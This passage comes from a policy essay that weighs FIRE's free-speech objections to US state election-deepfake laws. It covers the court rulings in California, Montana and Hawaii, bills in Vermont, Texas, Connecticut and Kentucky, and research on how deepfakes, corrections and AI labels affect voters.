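The brief also argues that AB 2655 covers trivial harm, because "materially" describes how much the editing changes the media, and even slight harm to reputation is enough if it is likely. FIRE's examples are a private message and a neighbour's post about a property line. These are less troubling than they sound, because a platform had to remove only content that someone reported and that it then verified as deceptive. The neighbour's post would also have to contain a deepfake. FIRE argues more convincingly that a platform will tend to remove a small post early if it fears the post may later spread widely.

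FIRE objects to the 120-day period because a candidate has time to answer a fake that appears months before the vote. The brief quotes an Illinois court's description of the case that might justify a restriction, an "eleventh-hour anonymous smear campaign". California counties start mailing ballots 29 days before an election, so about three of the four months pass before anyone can vote. The criticism of California's law is sound, but it also implies that a shorter period is easier to defend. HB 556 had a 30-day period, but FIRE's article on the bill does not acknowledge that this made it narrower.

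For both trivial harm and duration, the brief cites *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, a case about an Ohio law against false statements in campaigns. An anti-abortion group had planned a billboard accusing Representative Steven Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and he complained to the state elections commission. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled only that the group could challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution. The Sixth Circuit struck the law down in 2016, partly because it penalized false statements that were not material. In its passage on duration, FIRE's brief wrongly credits the 2016 ruling to the Supreme Court. The mistake matters because the Ninth Circuit must follow the Supreme Court but not the Sixth Circuit.

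### The Vermont mailer

Much can depend on a bill's phrasing, as in Coleman's example of a mailer that pairs a rival's real words with an unflattering picture. Suppose the rival spoke at a school board meeting and the picture shows her on a yacht.

Under the text Coleman quoted, the mailer must first contain "synthetic media". It does if the campaign used software to put her on the yacht, because the definition includes a false picture of a person's "environment". The bill probably would not apply if the campaign printed a genuine photograph of her on a yacht beside the quotation, since nobody manipulated the image. The bill also requires an intent to injure her reputation, influence the outcome or otherwise deceive a voter, which any campaign mailer has. Finally, the picture must show her doing something that did not occur, or give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different" impression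 from the original, as the yacht would but a plain studio background would not.

As Coleman warned, the bill did cover some mailers with accurate quotations. He claimed that such a mailer does no harm to the election. That is true of the mailer with the studio background but doubtful for the one with the yacht, which could lead voters to believe something false about how she lives.

The campaign could still send the mailer with a disclaimer. A House-Senate committee discussed the wording on February 3, 2026, in a meeting that Golden Dome VT transcribed. Members preferred New Hampshire's label, under which the media is described as something that "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". That label would be misleading on Coleman's mailer, because the speech did occur.

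By then legislators had also rewritten the definition. In the Senate's version, the media had to look realistic to a reasonable person and either injure a candidate's reputation or be intended to "unduly influence" the outcome with materially false information. The falsity requirement would protect an accurate mailer better than the earlier text, but the reputation test could still cover a true quotation that hurts a candidate. The members also debated whether a fake should have to appear "realistic" or "authentic". Their lawyer suggested checking a dictionary, though he doubted that the choice raised a legal problem.

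### Three complaints in Montana

Coleman predicted that candidates would use S.23 against their critics. He cited *Driehaus* to warn that a complaint can tie up a speaker in the days before an election, even if it later fails. Montana's 2025 law, SB 25, soon tested that prediction. Its definition of a deepfake shares S.23's language about a "fundamentally different understanding or impression", and the law also applies to people who "knew or should have known". It covers the 60 days before voting starts, exempts satire without defining it, and allows other deepfakes that carry a state-written label. Candidates can sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss, or complain to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices.

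Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government. In 2026 it sent mailers with AI-altered pictures of legislators. Two showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins, to criticize their votes on gender-related bills. Another showed a candidate holding a gas pump that poured dollar bills, with the price as an "Arm" and a "Leg". AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that three candidates filed complaints. Monforton and Schulman (2026) attribute the complaints to the candidates "and their campaign affiliates" in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

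One complaint dates from April 20, and the commissioner, Chris Gallus, wrote to Bartel about it nine days later. Bartel sued on May 6. The complaints stayed open through the June primary. On August 20, the day before a court hearing, Gallus declared that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). He added that he needed no further facts to decide this, which makes the four-month wait harder to justify.

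The episode largely supports FIRE's prediction. People used the law against a group that had criticized them, and the exemption for satire did not prevent an investigation of the group during the campaign. The episode does not show that the complainants acted in bad faith. No one would take the gas pump literally, but a voter could believe that a candidate had worn a pronoun pin, and Bartel's own lawyers describe his mailers as using "realistic" AI content. Three complaints about one committee are also weak evidence of how often this will happen elsewhere.

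Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on September 16, holding that the promised dismissals did not end the dispute. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she found the plaintiffs' fear of enforcement legitimate. According to AI Challenge Watch, she found the law content-based, viewpoint-based and not narrowly tailored to the state's compelling interest in protecting elections. Citing *Trump v. CASA*, she limited the order to Bartel and his committee. They could run their ads before the November election, but other Montanans still had to label theirs or rely on the undefined exemption for satire.

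## Is the restriction or the label needed?

Judge Watters blocked Montana's law even though she accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting its elections. FIRE concedes less in its 2026 brief on AB 2655, California's law for platforms, calling it "questionable" whether a state has even a legitimate interest in shielding people from false speech during a campaign. FIRE adds that California would lose anyway, because the state has not shown that deepfakes are a real problem.

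### The claim that deepfakes have changed no election

FIRE and TechFreedom told the Ninth Circuit that "no evidence suggests deepfakes have had a meaningful impact on domestic elections". They cited five works to support this and the related claim that deceptive media and political ads have little influence on voters. Three of the five appeared before the November 2024 election, the oldest in August 2023. FIRE made a similar claim in its explainer on October 11, 2024, before most Americans had voted.

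One of the five is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a Knight First Amendment Institute review by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case the WIRED AI Elections Project had collected from 2024 elections worldwide, identified what each creator used AI for, and estimated the cost of making similar content without it. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* quotes their finding that half of the uses were not deceptive. Reason reports that in the 39 deceptive cases, a hired actor, video editor or Photoshop expert could have made similar content for a few hundred dollars at most.

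Kapoor and Narayanan's findings support FIRE's view that deepfakes are an old kind of lie made with new tools. The findings are poor evidence on whether deepfakes affect elections, because Kapoor and Narayanan measured purpose and cost, not how many voters saw a fake or believed it. A fake that costs little to make can still mislead voters. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review that the brief does not cite, is more useful to FIRE. It concludes that people overestimated generative AI's influence on the 2024 results, partly because mass persuasion is hard and campaigns struggle to reach the people they want to persuade.

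Judges who struck down deepfake laws have not accepted this part of FIRE's case. In his ruling on AB 2839, which covers people who distribute deepfakes, Judge Mendez found California's interest compelling. Relying on the state's expert, he found that political deepfakes can influence how people vote, keep some from voting, and weaken trust in results. The real case he named was the New Hampshire robocall, which is not a good example of an impaired election. The state's election commission testified that the call had no discernible effect on turnout, according to *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy*, an opinion article in The Daily Beast.

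In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), U.S. District Judge Shanlyn Park of the District of Hawaii also found a compelling interest, on a thinner record. The case concerned Act 191, Hawaii's 2024 law on deceptive election media. The record did not show whether the legislature had considered any real deepfake, and no research before Park clearly supported the legislature's claim that deepfakes lead to election violence. But studies cited by the state's experts persuaded her that deepfakes can confuse viewers and lead them to dismiss real evidence.

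Both judges accepted a plausible risk of harm as enough. FIRE wants proof, and *Brown* and *281 Care Committee* give it good grounds to demand it. Neither judge had to decide whether proof was required, because both laws failed on narrow tailoring.

### Exposure, belief and votes

A voter may see a fake, believe it, or vote differently because of it. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

Americans saw AI-made political media in 2026. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) published their count in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*. By late that month, Dale Leal (2026) put the number of commercials above 200 in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. These totals cover ads made with AI, whether or not they misled anyone. Fakes posted on social media may reach fewer people. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found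 that most came from obscure accounts and had small audiences, but that highly realistic fabricated images, though rare, drew more engagement than most other political fakes.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports on a Utah Valley University study that reached the conclusion in the article's title. That is a reason to take deepfakes seriously, but it doesn't mean they are unusually persuasive, since real political ads tend to persuade few people.

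Experts also worry that fakes can make people doubt what is true, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). Dade Phelan, a former speaker of the Texas House, told colleagues that some of his voters refused to believe Donald Trump had endorsed his opponent, although he had. Phelan blamed a flood of false ads and mailers, so AI may have had little to do with their disbelief.

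There is little evidence that deepfakes have changed votes. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana blamed a deepfake ad for contributing to his defeat, but a losing candidate's own explanation is weak evidence. After the midterms, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, had won his Senate race in Texas. His victory shows that a candidate can win despite deepfakes, though he might have won by more without them.

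*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the best recent experiment on AI persuasion, tested conversations with AI rather than deepfakes. It enrolled 4,423 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Two months of covert persuasion barely changed their views, so one fake video probably won't change many people's. But a fake can supply a shocking "fact" about a candidate, which ordinary persuasion cannot.

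FIRE's claim has held up well through the 2026 midterms, better than its citations alone would justify. But it is still a claim about the absence of evidence, and none of this research could detect a fake that moved a few hundred votes in a close local race, where there are also the fewest fact-checkers and reporters. Defenders of the laws can also reply that tricking a voter is harmful even if it doesn't change who wins.

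### Can correction do the job?

Even if a state proves that deepfakes cause harm, it must use the least restrictive means of preventing that harm. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that, for political lies, the search for such means "will nearly always begin and end with counterspeech", meaning correction, criticism or fact-checking.

Mendez largely agreed. He suggested that California could encourage fact-checking, fund education about AI or form committees to combat false election content. The plaintiffs' expert had pointed to two solutions that people were already using at scale on X: Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, and the built-in chatbot, Grok. California's expert answered that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. Mendez held that the state had offered no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

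Grok was a doubtful choice. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. A chatbot may be able to refute the claim that voting machines are rigged but fail to notice that a recording of an official saying so is fake.

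The evidence for crowd-sourced correction is better. In the Hawaii case, the plaintiffs' expert cited studies in which it reduced both the spread of misinformation and engagement with it. The state's expert replied that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work. Park called counterspeech a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence". The experts agreed that media literacy education helps people identify deepfakes, but the state's expert objected mainly that it would need more resources than a ban. Park rejected that objection because the Supreme Court does not let states restrict speech to save effort.

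These rulings depend heavily on the burden of proof. A state loses if the evidence on counterspeech is mixed, so neither decision establishes that corrections reach most of the people who saw a fake. The brief asserts, without citing a source, that if the internet spreads lies faster, it must also spread corrections faster. But research on social media has found that political falsehoods often travel faster and farther than the truth, as Hoodline's *Fake Hug Mailer Throws Austin Into AI Campaign Chaos* (2026) notes. The brief also says that counterspeech "is already working", but the article it cites reports a study of "inoculation", in which people get a warning before they see a fake. Such warnings helped people spot political deepfakes, which is a good argument for education whether or not later corrections reach the people who saw a fake.

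Timing is the hardest problem for FIRE because a fake that appears the night before an election leaves almost no time for a reply. FIRE's own brief quotes Justice Brandeis, who preferred more speech to enforced silence "if there be time" to expose a falsehood. It also distinguishes *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place on election day. Both support a much shorter restricted period than California's 120 days or Hawaii's, which ran from February of an election year to the general election in November.

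Even with a ban, a deepfake released just before an election will usually do its damage before any penalty, because courts can rarely act within a few hours. The ban can only deter people who expect to be caught. Fast removal by platforms would do more, but California's AB 2655 required that, and a federal court held that Section 230 preempted it.

A narrower law already covers some late fakes. The plaintiffs in Hawaii pointed out that the state's election fraud statute covers people who knowingly publish false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about when, where and how to vote. That would cover a fake video of a candidate quitting the race, whatever technology produced it. Hawaii's lawyers did not directly respond to this point. The statute would not solve the problem of a late fake that shows a candidate taking a bribe.

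### Labels as compelled speech

FIRE objects to mandatory labels mainly because they compel speech, although a label seems milder than a restriction since the speaker can still publish. FIRE also argues that labels cast suspicion on harmless uses of AI, such as improving a video's quality or generating footage of a cornfield. People who get used to labels may then trust fakes that lack them.

Hawaii's law tested the compelled speech objection, because a distributor could avoid its penalties by adding a disclaimer. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text. If the creator had altered existing media, the disclaimer also had to cite the original. One plaintiff, Hawaii resident O'Brien, wanted to post an AI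 image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels", a joke that the disclaimer would have ruined.

On January 30, 2026, Park held the law unconstitutional on its face and for vagueness. She ruled that the disclaimer was itself a content-based regulation because it changed what the speakers were saying. Hawaii settled in May and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a case page from ADF, which represented the plaintiffs.

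Defenders compare AI labels to campaign finance notices. Phelan made this comparison for his Texas bill. Political ads must already disclose who paid for them, and his bill would also require them to disclose that the media had been altered. The argument is serious because the Supreme Court upheld funding disclaimers in *Citizens United* (2010) under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.

Mendez rejected the comparison for AB 2839's satire label. He reasoned that satirists work in a creative setting, where any compelled words intrude on the work, and that even a pure transparency rule must pass strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. The label's required size was another problem because it would have filled the screen in many videos. California offered to drop the size rule, but Mendez found that the law would then require labels from satirists but not from people who set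 out to deceive.

His point about creative work is weak when applied to a candidate's attack ad, but the rule on noncommercial speech would still apply. Unlike a "paid for by" notice, which identifies the speaker, "this did not occur" is a judgment on the message. A short, neutral statement that an ad contains AI-generated images falls between the two, and neither judge ruled on one.

### Texas, Connecticut and Kentucky

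Phelan's bill, HB 366, closely resembled the campaign finance model. The Texas Tribune describes it as covering officeholders, candidates and political committees that spent more than $100 on political advertising and used substantially altered media. The bill would have required a label designed by the Texas Ethics Commission and made leaving it off a misdemeanor. Phelan exempted superficial changes, such as those to brightness and color.

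FIRE's *Don't let Texas criminalize free political speech* (2025) objected that HB 366 would have required labels even on media that misled nobody, with no exception for satire, so a picture that gave an opponent a giant cartoon head would have needed one. This is a fair criticism. FIRE also warned that a private citizen could reach the $100 threshold by boosting a post, which would not follow if the Tribune's description of who was covered is right. The House passed the bill 102 to 40, but it died in the Senate over free speech concerns, Hoodline reports.

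Connecticut's HB 5342 aimed more directly at deception. It would have banned realistic fakes for 90 days before an election unless they carried a disclaimer and a link to the original media, and it exempted parody that no reasonable person would believe. Stephanie Thomas, the secretary of the state, told legislators that these exceptions balanced the bill. Coleman told Inside Investigator that the bill still compelled speech, let courts block speech before anyone shared it, and left bloggers and freelance journalists out of its news exemption. Two committees approved the bill, but the House did not vote on it. The last entry in the Connecticut General Assembly's *HB 5342* (2026) is from April 20, when the bill went on the House calendar.

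Kentucky had already enacted SB 4 when FIRE asked legislators to change it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, Coleman (2026) testified on January 12 that Sections 4 and 5 tied disclosure and assessment requirements to expressive uses of AI, which risked compelling political speech. He asked for "targeted revisions" instead of repeal, a more moderate request than FIRE made in Texas.

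### What labels do to viewers

Labels help only if speakers use them, and many do not. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They checked 505 X posts with images that software had flagged as AI-made and found no disclosures. Most state laws require labels only on deceptive media, so these campaigns may not have broken any law. Overall, candidates who ran under a deepfake law used about as much AI as those who did not. Federal candidates under such laws used slightly less, though the researchers caution that the laws may not be the reason.

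A label can also be too small to notice. The Senate Republicans' deepfake of Talarico carried the words "AI Generated" in tiny type, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Legislators could require larger labels, but such a requirement is more likely to be unconstitutional.

People who notice a label may still find the message persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave participants messages about public policies and told them that the author was an AI, that the author was a human, or nothing about the author. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far the messages shifted opinions. The result was the same among only the 1,515 people who believed the label. However, labels could work better on deepfakes than on policy arguments,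 because a fake video depends on viewers thinking it is real, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

Good evidence supports FIRE's worry about suspicion. Using a nationally representative sample, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content about a universal basic income seem less accurate, and warned that they could undermine trust in accurate information. The labels did not make people more distrustful in general. A label's wording also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which people understood "AI Generated" as describing how something was made, but took "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. California's satire label and Hawaii's disclaimer both used "manipulated".

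The same work tested labels on images in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Labels made false claims with AI images less credible, but they did the same to true claims with AI images. They also made false claims with unlabelled, human-made images more credible. This last result supports the concern about false trust, although the misleading images in that comparison were not deepfakes.

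Labels that warn of deception may be more useful than labels that mention AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but deception warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. Deception warnings are riskier for a state, though, because an official would have to decide which political messages are misleading.

AI labels may also hurt challengers more than incumbents. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was mandatory. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers use somewhat more AI than incumbents. If both results hold for campaign ads, a broad label rule would slightly favor the incumbents who wrote it. A rule limited to deceptive fakes would avoid most of this effect.

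### FIRE's poll

FIRE has also tried to show that voters share its priorities. It commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to interview 2,005 registered voters online on May 13–15, 2025, with a margin of error of two percentage points. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them. When asked to choose, 47% prioritized protecting free speech in politics, even if some deceptive content gets through, and 37% prioritized stopping deceptive content. Many more, 81%, were concerned that officials would abuse rules on AI election content to suppress criticism.

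"Strongly support" is a generous description of 47%, and other answers were less favorable to FIRE. Sixty percent thought sharing AI-generated content harms the electoral process more than government regulation of it does. Two-thirds called it unacceptable to use AI to make a realistic ad showing a candidate at an event they never attended. Ryne Weiss, FIRE's research director, acknowledged that free speech advocates "have their work cut out for them".
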